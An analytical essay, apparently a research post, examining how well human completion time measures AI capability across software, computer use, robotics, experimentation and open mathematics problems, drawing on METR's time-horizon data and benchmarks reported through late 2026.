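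Forecasts of when models will manage month-long software tasks can also still work in principle, because they depend on the trend continuing, not on the scale having equal steps. But the data are weaker evidence that the trend will continue than the straight line on METR's chart suggests. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the TH1.1 results and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

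## Computer use, physical work and tasks that need experiments

Most evidence about time horizons comes from software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics and programming contests, computer use, video and self-driving.

METR ran no new experiments, so it used coarser data. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a model's time horizon and how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the same steepness as on its software tasks, where each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people two minutes and a model completes 30% of them. Its odds of failure are 7 to 3, so the tasks are about 1.4 doublings longer than those it would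 complete half the time, and its time horizon is about 45 seconds. If each doubling multiplied the odds by only 1.35, the same score would give a time horizon of 17 seconds. On METR's own tasks, estimates made this way were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

For some benchmarks, METR also adjusted task times to account for failed human attempts. On OSWorld, a set of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, only 72% of human attempts succeeded, so METR counted a two-minute task as 2.8 minutes.

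Time horizons for software, science and mathematics ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model controls the mouse and keyboard based on what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task, and noted that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

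The similar growth rates suggest that AI will be able to do long computer-use tasks later, but they don't suggest that it will be able to do long tasks in every field. METR had few domains with short time horizons, and said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### Long videos and freelance pay

METR left out benchmarks on which the time humans take on a task hardly predicted whether models succeeded. It excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Steady growth in the remaining domains therefore can't show that human time works as a measure everywhere.

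Video is the clearest exception. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a 50% "time horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps than one about a short video. METR also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of the video, and the length of those parts made almost no difference to its accuracy.

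The other exception is SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance programming jobs where pay didn't predict whether models succeeded. METR suggests reporting the share of the total pay a model would earn, rather than converting pay into a time horizon.

Neither exception is strong evidence against using human time as a yardstick, because neither benchmark measured it. A long video or a high fee doesn't always mean a long task, since a person can skip through an hour-long video in a few minutes and a client may pay extra for urgent work. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, offers more direct evidence because experts recorded their times. Those times seemed to predict which questions the weaker GPT-4 Turbo would miss, but they predicted the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses poorly. However, the set is small and its questions don't differ much in length.

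### Computer use since 2025

Models now score higher than METR's human figure for the original OSWorld tasks, though on an updated version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026 and the best system built around a model at 90%.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. When the benchmark came out in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

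Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the short tasks, so its two scores give a rough time horizon without assuming how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If every task took the median time for its set, the curve through both scores would fall to 50% at a task length of about 17 minutes. The earlier Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, or 7 hours 38 minutes after Barry's correction. By this estimate, computer-use horizons were still about 30 to 45 times shorter than software horizons.

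But the curve doesn't fit the shorter tasks in the new set. On the curve, Opus 4.8 has a 32% chance of completing a 45-minute task and a higher chance of completing any shorter one. The slightly weaker Opus 4.7 completed at most 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for AI, while 44% were hard.

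In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it almost without thinking. The model takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but the pop-up has moved by then. Thinking for longer makes the click less accurate because it gives the pop-up more time to move.

Scores have since risen. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% in June, with credit for partly finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 72.6%, also with partial credit, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without. If the curve's slope still holds, 41.7% implies a time horizon of about an hour, but Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run.

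### Coffee and robot arms

METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The estimate came from an experiment that philh described in the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. philh acted as Claude's robot body, sending it photos of a London flat and following its instructions. Claude mistook a Thermos mug for a coffee press and never asked to see the counter where the kettle was.

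A commenter counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes in an unfamiliar house. This gives one failure per 2.3 minutes of human time. If the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's half-life model, the chance of success falls to 50% for tasks that would take a person 0.69 × 2.3, or 1.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes, and these figures are based on one attempt in one kitchen.

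A person did the physical work, so the experiment tested vision and planning. Commenters later tried other models in their own kitchens. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with at most one mistake and Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on controlling a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen, and each attempt was limited to 40 actions. The best models averaged 45 to 48% with credit for partial progress, but they rarely finished a task. Some errors could not be undone, as when Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen cap and shot it out of reach.

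Leet and colleagues found that the best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This rate can't be compared with METR's doubling times, because the score is a percentage, which can't double for long, and they didn't time people on the tasks. Data on long physical tasks are scarce. *WorldOracle* (2026) found that many public datasets of robot manipulation consist mostly of recordings shorter than 30 seconds.

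Robots controlled by these models are slow, too. In one run in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reasoned about one movement after another, and the robot moved for only 2 minutes 40 seconds of the hour allowed. A time horizon doesn't count this delay, but some physical jobs have deadlines. The longest time limit that *Roboclock* (2026) sets for securing a tourniquet is 24 seconds, based on how long trained people take, so a robot that needs ten minutes fails even if it does everything correctly.

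### Two switches

In the bowl-stacking task, the bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave nearly the same reading with or without a bowl in the gripper. The only reliable way to tell was to try lifting. The stronger models did this consistently, while weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried to grasp them again.

Trying to lift the bowl is an intervention, and reasoning can't always replace one. For example, suppose switches A and B flip by themselves, and every second a log records their new positions, which don't depend on the previous ones. Each switch is on half the time, and the two agree 90% of the time. A might control B, B might control A, or a hidden timer might control both. In all three cases, both switches are on in 45% of the entries, both are off in 45%, and only one is on in 10%. Even with a million entries, nobody could tell from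 the log which case was true.

Setting a switch by hand overrides whatever normally controls it, and then the three cases look different:

| What controls what | Agreement when nobody interferes | Agreement when someone sets A | Agreement when someone sets B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B controls A | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A timer controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

One try isn't enough to tell whether A controls B, because B will match A half the time even if A has no effect on it. If B matches A 90% of the time when A does control it, each match multiplies the odds of control by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each mismatch divides them by 5. If the odds start even, 18 matches in 20 tries raise them to about 1,600 to 1.

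This task takes a person about 20 seconds, so it would rank among the easiest on METR's scale. The best model couldn't do it from the log alone, even with a year to think, but a much weaker model could if it were allowed to flip the switch. The obstacle is a lack of access, and human completion time doesn't measure what access a task requires.

### Ten hours of thought in a four-month season

Many experiments involve a long wait. Suppose an agronomist wants to know whether a new fertilizer increases the wheat harvest. Leaving aside the work in the field, the trial takes 10 hours of thinking time for design and analysis, but the wheat takes four months, or about 2,900 hours, to grow. Faster reasoning would produce the result only slightly sooner.

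The ten-hour figure is better for judging whether a model can run the trial, since waiting for wheat to grow takes no skill. If the trial counted as a four-month task, a model could get a very long time horizon by sowing seeds and waiting. The four months matter far more for predicting when the result will arrive, or how fast a series of discoveries could follow.

Thinking can replace some of the waiting. An agronomist who tests 20 fertilizers on neighboring plots learns in one season what would take 20 seasons if she tested them one at a time. But if each trial depends on the result of the last, three trials take at least a year. A task description would therefore need both the hours of work and the shortest elapsed time that a good plan allows. METR records only the hours, which is reasonable for software tasks where tests run quickly.

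### Games without instructions

A game in which every move has an immediate effect tests only the skill of experimenting, without the wait for results. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of 135 such games, played on a grid of colored cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press buttons, see what changes, guess what counts as winning, and then apply what it has learned to harder levels.

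The median attempt by members of the public took 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. The foundation says that people can solve every game, but it required only that at least two of about ten testers finish each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that only 2 of 14 people completed.

The score counts actions and ignores thinking time. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the AI takes, then squares the result, so an AI that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%. This penalizes a program that tries every button at random.

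When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. It had a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks but could do almost nothing in games that take people eight minutes. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of what had happened. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97% with software that Duke University researchers had built to help models play. In another, it scored zero with or without the software.

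The gap closed within six months. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8%, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra With Major Gains in Computer Use and Cybersecurity* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its written notes between moves, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second setup Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

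Astra can clearly learn by acting, at least in games like these, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and each game has a definite goal. Real experiments often have none of these advantages.

### Paying for evidence

In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a list of variables with meaningless names and has to find out which ones directly affect an outcome, and by how much. It can spend a fixed budget on observations or on experiments, which are noisy and use up more of it. The system is simulated, so results arrive at once.

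The agent has to run a controlled experiment, not just flip a switch. Suppose A controls C, and C controls B. If the agent changes A, B changes too, but only through C. To find out whether A also affects B directly, the agent must hold C fixed while it changes A.

Most of the 13 models tested were poor at this. In the version with linear effects, Liu and colleagues attributed 94% of the errors they could trace to the design of experiments and the rest to how models interpreted the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when they gave it results from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the results came from uncontrolled experiments.

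A larger budget improved the agent's answers but not its method. In one test, a budget 125 times as large raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of cases. Giving the agent basic statistical tools on the original budget worked slightly better than the larger budget, because the tools let it learn more from cheap observations. Analysis can replace many experiments here, unlike with the switch log, because the agent can observe every relevant variable and knows which one is the outcome.

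GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and in one comparison it found exactly the right causes every time. Three other models ran such experiments only after getting written instructions, and scored 87%, 73% and 40%. Liu and colleagues give no human times, so nobody can convert these results into a time horizon.

### A separate domain or a missing dimension

Arguably, experimenting is just another domain with its own time horizon, currently shorter than the one for software. METR expects horizons to differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and computer use is consistent with this. Astra's success at the ARC games also supports this view, since it suggests that models can catch up in learning by acting, just as they caught up in programming.

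But we can't use the ARC games to test whether longer experimental tasks are also harder for AI, as a time horizon requires, because most of the games take people about the same time. Models went from almost zero to almost 100% on them. One could call this a rise in the time horizon from below eight minutes to above it, but the human times wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers 17 machine-learning tasks that allow only five scored submissions each. Several AI models estimated how long a researcher would need to reach different scores, and GPT-5's time horizon was shorter for high scores than for low ones. The post suggests that a high score may take a good idea and some trial and error, while a low score may take only a lot of routine code. If so, AI would find the routine work much easier even when both take a person equally long. The evidence is weak because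 nobody timed any people, and the author's own guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than the models' estimates. If the pattern is real, dividing work into domains won't be enough, because the mix of routine work and experiment varies within each domain.

Treating experiments as a separate domain works best for the skill of designing them, which AI is acquiring quickly. It doesn't work for access or waiting, which aren't abilities a model can improve. Even a model that designs experiments perfectly needs permission to run them, and has to wait four months for wheat to grow if the experiment requires it.

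## Open mathematics problems and tasks that need conjecture

Mathematicians rarely need permission to test an idea, and they don't have to wait for a physical process such as wheat growing. They mostly get stuck because nobody has had the right idea yet. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task. Nobody has solved an open problem, so it has no human completion time and can't be placed on METR's scale.

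AI solved many open mathematics problems in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. The ranking measures how much people write about a problem, not how hard it is, but many people have usually tried and failed to solve the famous ones.

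djbinder found no support for some people's view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 counterexamples in that release, or 21%.

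Results are different for less famous problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from papers posted since February 2026. The models produced candidate solutions for about 60% of them, and counterexamples were 1.3 times as common as proofs. Counterexamples were probably more common because hardly anyone has tested a conjecture from a recent paper, whereas people have searched for counterexamples to famous conjectures for years. Some of the counterexamples were also technicalities, such as a group with only one element, that the conjecture was clearly not meant to cover.

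### VP ≠ VNP

One of the November 2026 results concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix, a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up every product formed by taking one number from each row and each column. The only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

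A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that computes it in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there wasn't one.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the exact statement in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a calculation that uses only additions and multiplications and can reuse its intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose circuits grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains all of VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. So VP and VNP differ exactly when the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

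On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that they differ, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many steps, where c is some positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2:

number of steps ≥ 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

A fixed power n^k can be written as 2^(k × log n). For any k, c × (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k × log n, so no fixed power is enough. If c were 1, the bound would pass n³ only for matrices with more than 134 million rows. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

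*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The model also wrote about 73,000 lines of code that let the program Lean check the reasoning. The proof divides the problem into two cases. One uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The other uses diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object different from every entry on a list.

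Measuring the problem's length by the total hours people spent on it over 47 years would capture the history of the field rather than the work Anthropic's proof required. Many of those hours went into a research program that approached the problem through algebraic geometry, and Fortnow notes that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

### Waiting for an idea

Suppose a problem needs a single idea, and an expert has the same small chance of finding it in every hour of work. If the average wait is 1,000 hours, the chance of success within t hours is:

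chance of success = 1 − e^(−t / 1,000)

For 100 hours this gives 9.5%. If METR let each expert try for 100 hours and timed only those who succeeded, their times would average about 49 hours, because the idea is almost equally likely to come at any point in the 100 hours. The task would look about twenty times shorter than it is. The geometric mean, which METR uses, would be about 36 hours.

The recorded time also barely changes when the problem gets harder:

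| Average wait for the idea | Chance of success within 100 hours | Average time of those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 63% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 49 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 1% | 50 hours |

A hundredfold difference in difficulty changes the average by only 8 hours, since the average mostly reflects when people stop trying.

Estimating the average time to solve a problem requires counting the hours spent on failed attempts. Suppose 100 experts each work for up to 100 hours on a problem that takes 1,000 hours on average. They will spend about 9,500 hours altogether, and 9 or 10 of them will succeed. Dividing the total hours by the number of successes gives about 1,000, the correct average. Nobody has solved an open problem, so the same method can only set a lower limit. After 300,000 hours without success, a statistician could be 95% confident that the average is more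 than 100,000 hours but couldn't say whether it is 200,000 or 20 million.

Nobody records such hours. Aaronson mentions that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years trying to find a faster way to compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. METR's convention would leave out those two years. In November 2026 three researchers published a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and credited its main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra.

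Ten experts working separately would find the idea after 100 hours on average instead of 1,000. METR doesn't count work as one long task if people can share it out like this, so its rule excludes the problem even though nobody could divide it into ten parts. Cunningham's proposal to measure how long a large team would need doesn't help much, because a thousand experts would find the idea in about an hour.

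AI companies can put thousands of agents on one problem. The Next Web reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After about 88 hours, the agents proved that a solution can break down in finite time. One agent would have needed a century to do that much work.

The tenfold gain assumes that the searches are independent, which real ones often aren't. Ten experts with the same training may all overlook the same idea, and ten copies of one model are even more likely to. Many problems are also solved gradually, so someone who has worked for 500 hours is closer to the answer than a beginner, and adding people helps less.

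Searching on this scale also cannot explain most of OpenAI's October results. Leech and colleagues report that each took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. But the company tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372. If the failed attempts took as long, it spent about 32 hours per result. Timing only successes therefore makes AI look fast, for the same reason that it makes hard problems look quick to solve.

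### Proving a statement and choosing one

Mathematicians also use the word "conjecture" for a statement they believe but can't prove. Thinking of a good one is a different skill from proving it, and most of the solved problems tested only the proving. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the usual method. Someone finds a problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publish, gives it to a model with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The model doesn't have to decide whether the problem is worth solving, because the mathematician already did that by publishing it.

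That decision is difficult even though new problems are easy to produce. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave the example of working out the 10^10^10th digit of pi, which nobody has done but which would teach us nothing. Tao worries that AI is using up the worthwhile problems, and compares mathematics to a country that runs out of drinking water beside an ocean.

Human time is a particularly poor measure of skill at making conjectures. Once someone has thought of a conjecture, writing it down takes minutes, but others may need decades to find out whether it was a good one. Valiant surely needed much less time to ask his question than the 47 years it went unanswered, so asking it would count as the easier task on METR's scale.

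### Studies of AI-generated conjectures

In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (November 2026), Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar asked Claude Opus 5.5 for one new conjecture based on each of 30 mathematics papers. The model had up to an hour and $7 of computing per paper. One version of the agent could search the literature freely. The other had to build a graph of the theorems it read, recording how each one changed an earlier one, for instance by dropping a condition or covering more cases.

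One paper was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow their original pattern again, shifted by a whole number. Both agents tried to extend this to a family of similar games and found that whole-number shifts didn't work. The unrestricted agent went back to the original game and proposed a small refinement. The agent with the graph followed citations to a 2009 paper in which the shifts were fractions, and proposed a general rule that covered both results.

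Three AI models compared the two conjectures for each paper. They preferred the one from the graph 50 times and the other 29 times, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the graph's in 8 cases. The AI judges rated the graph's conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible, and nobody has proved any of them. Since AI agents wrote all the conjectures, the study can't show whether they are as good as a mathematician's.

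*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) did compare AI with people, but in research on language processing instead of mathematics. It had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned research ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from other experts, and each project took about 100 hours. Reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the main figures:

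| Reviewers' scores | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness expected from the proposal | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness after the work | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Fall in novelty score | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Fall in overall score | 1.98 | 0.63 |

The AI ideas looked better than the human ideas at first, but they clearly lost that lead when people tried them. The final difference in effectiveness is too small to show that the human ideas were better. The people who carried out the projects changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, so their changes probably didn't make the ideas worse.

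The AI ideas came from models much weaker than those of late 2026, which may do better. But the study also raises a doubt about newer work by Kambhamettu and colleagues. Their judges, who also saw an AI referee's assessment of each conjecture, favored the more ambitious ones. Nobody had spent 100 hours working on any of the conjectures, so the ambitious ones might lose their lead too.

One way to reduce this problem is to have the AI try to prove its own conjectures. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that computes many examples of a mathematical object and trains a small model to predict some property of them. The agent examines the model to see what its predictions depend on, turns that into a conjecture, searches for counterexamples, and revises the conjecture if it finds any. It can attempt a proof at any stage.

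Zeng and colleagues tried the agent on five broad questions from a survey that the mathematician Richard Stanley published in 2000, and it proved new results on four. On the fifth, it mostly rediscovered known facts, and a counterexample refuted one of its conjectures, that a known rule about the largest part of certain number patterns would also hold for the two largest parts together.

The agent also needed help at a decisive point. One of Stanley's questions concerns whole numbers that count geometric arrangements, and the agent was studying a test that uses only some of the dimensions to detect when such a number is zero. It found zeros that the test could detect only by using at least five dimensions, then others that required six, then seven, and it went on collecting larger examples. The researchers told it to look for a construction that would work for every size. It found one and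 proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

The agent found the proof, but the researchers had noticed which question the examples raised. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) reports that a standard the mathematician Bryan Birch proposed for machine discoveries requires, among other conditions, that the AI make the discovery without human intervention. This result doesn't meet that condition, though one hint in 61 sessions of work on the question is little help.

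### Does the yardstick understate AI here?

The solved problems suggest that human time greatly understates what AI can do in mathematics. In mid-2025, METR estimated the best models' time horizons for mathematics at a few hours at most. A year and a half later, models were answering questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Those questions must be much higher on the scale of human time, if they can be placed on it at all.

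But how much further depends almost entirely on a guess about how long the problems would take a person. OpenAI fully solved about 63% of the 372 problems, which is 6% of the 4,000 it tried. Suppose each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, as on METR's software tasks. If each of the 4,000 problems would take one person a working year, the model's time horizon would be about 75 hours. If each would take ten years, it would be about 750 hours. Nobody knows which guess is closer. The 6% also shows that a model can have a few spectacular successes and still fail on most of the problems it tries.

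These successes hardly test the part of conjecture that involves choosing questions, because people had already chosen and stated the problems. They do test the ability to come up with ideas, because a long proof needs many that the problem statement doesn't supply. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians discuss AI, collected responses to OpenAI's October release. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, found that the model had used a trick of his to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. Seeing that his trick applied to both problems was a new idea.

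Sometimes mathematicians have to work out what to prove before they can prove it. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and for more than fifty years nobody knew the value of ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that many of his colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI's models proved in October that it is at most 9/4 and in November that it is at least 9/4. The models had to find the right value as well as prove it, and the value most favored by experts would have misled them.

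AI can clearly form hypotheses when someone else has set the goal, and human completion time doesn't measure how well it does this. There is much less evidence that AI can set the goal itself. Kambhamettu and colleagues' agent proposed conjectures that other models rated highly, and Zeng and colleagues' agent proved some of its own conjectures, but within questions that Stanley had posed. Neither study shows that AI can start a line of research as fruitful as Valiant's. Finding out would take years, because other mathematicians would first have to work on the AI's questions.

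## METR's November 2026 update with week-long and judgment tasks

METR had its own staff decide whether the organization wanted to use AI proposals, and published the results on November 20, 2026. A research organization can make such a decision much sooner than it can learn whether an AI has asked a fruitful mathematical question, which may take decades. The same update introduced TH2, which has tasks much longer than any in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues concentrated on abilities that could speed up AI research, including judging what is worth doing and finishing long programming jobs.

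### A working week

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is about eight times the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of November 2025.

If the figure is a 50% time horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, Astra is still far from dependable on such tasks. If each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, as on METR's earlier software tasks, Astra would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person 8 hours, 36% of two-week tasks and 24% of month-long tasks. The longest tasks in TH1.1 took 30 hours, which is too short to measure such a time horizon well.

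The result came sooner than Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, had expected. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Astra came out in September. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since her forecast, but the longer tasks didn't stop the trend.

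### Estimating the length of long tasks

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal. This was already true of long tasks in TH1.1, and the cost of timing people helps explain why. METR has typically used about three successful attempts per task, and only about half of its baseliners' attempts succeeded. A 40-hour task would therefore take about six attempts and 240 hours of skilled work, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. At $50 to $100 an hour, that would cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses. Few professionals can take a week off for such a task, and more of them would probably give up than on a two-hour task.

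An estimate for a single task can be badly wrong. For METR's earlier tasks, 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the actual length. If the TH2 estimates are about as accurate, a task listed at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

Independent errors partly cancel out across tasks, so a typical error of a factor of 4 on each task shrinks to about 1.3 in the average length of 25 tasks. But if the people making the estimates all tend to forget the same things, such as how long it takes to find a fault in someone else's code, adding tasks doesn't reduce the resulting error.

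Errors like these matter more now that METR times mostly the shorter tasks and estimates the longer ones. Going from 5 hours to 40 took about ten months, which is three doublings at about 3.3 months each. If the tasks listed at 40 hours really took 20, there were two doublings at 5 months each, and if they took 80, there were four at 2.5 months each.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. He compares this with about four months on the original chart, but that figure covers only the chart's more recent models.

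The comparison with TH1.1 is closer. In TH1.1, time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The new figure of about 110 days is inside that interval. METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Because the new figure falls between 89 and 131 days, it is weak evidence of either a speed-up or a slowdown.

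The table starts from five hours in November 2025 and shows where each rate would have put the best model ten months later.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Time horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 54 hours |
| November 2026 update | 110 days | 34 hours |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |

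A 40-hour working week is closest to the second row, but this doesn't independently confirm the 3.6-month rate if METR used Astra's own result to calculate it. The measurement is also too imprecise to distinguish between the first three rows. With the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 either way, the 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. Only the 196-day rate gives a figure outside that range.

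### MCI and the missing break

METR's update also introduced the METR Capability Index (MCI). An early use was to check an apparent sudden speedup in AI progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published how well 13 of its base models, meaning models before the later stages of training, predict text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, depending on how one fits the trend.

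If better prediction makes a model more capable, MCI should have started to rise faster at about the same time. It didn't, and neither did a similar index from Epoch AI.

Three METR researchers, including Kinniment, suggested an explanation in December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indexes allow models to write at length, so a model can score higher while its predictions hardly improve. OpenAI's earlier progress may have come more from better use of written reasoning, and its recent progress more from better prediction. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its research reports.

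Techkoll quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as writing that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains on Epoch's index but barely changed prediction error.

MCI therefore adds a useful second check on claims of acceleration. But progress could be speeding up even if MCI rises in a straight line, because a one-point gain on MCI, as on the other measures Gregory Lewis criticized, may represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

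### Designing an evaluation

TH2 and MCI still leave open whether models can do work that has no answer key. In one of the judgment tasks METR added, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

Good evaluations are hard to design because the designer has to predict what a model will do, and METR's experts can also get this wrong. When they hid the name of the "AR report" to make a search task messier, o1 did better. Human completion time is a poor guide to the difficulty of designing an evaluation, as it is for a mathematical conjecture. A person might write down an idea for an evaluation in an afternoon but need weeks to build it and find out whether it measures what it should.

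METR's staff are well placed to judge because they know which evaluations they need. A model, like a new contractor, lacks that knowledge and may propose something sensible that METR has already tried or can't run. Part of the gap could therefore reflect missing context, and giving models METR's internal discussions and past failures would be one way to find out how much.

How often people's designs would pass the same test also matters. Suppose METR would use one in ten of its own researchers' first ideas. Ten designs of equal quality would then have about a 35% chance of all failing, but fifty would have only a 0.5% chance. Finding no useful designs is therefore strong evidence of a gap only when there are many designs or people usually succeed.

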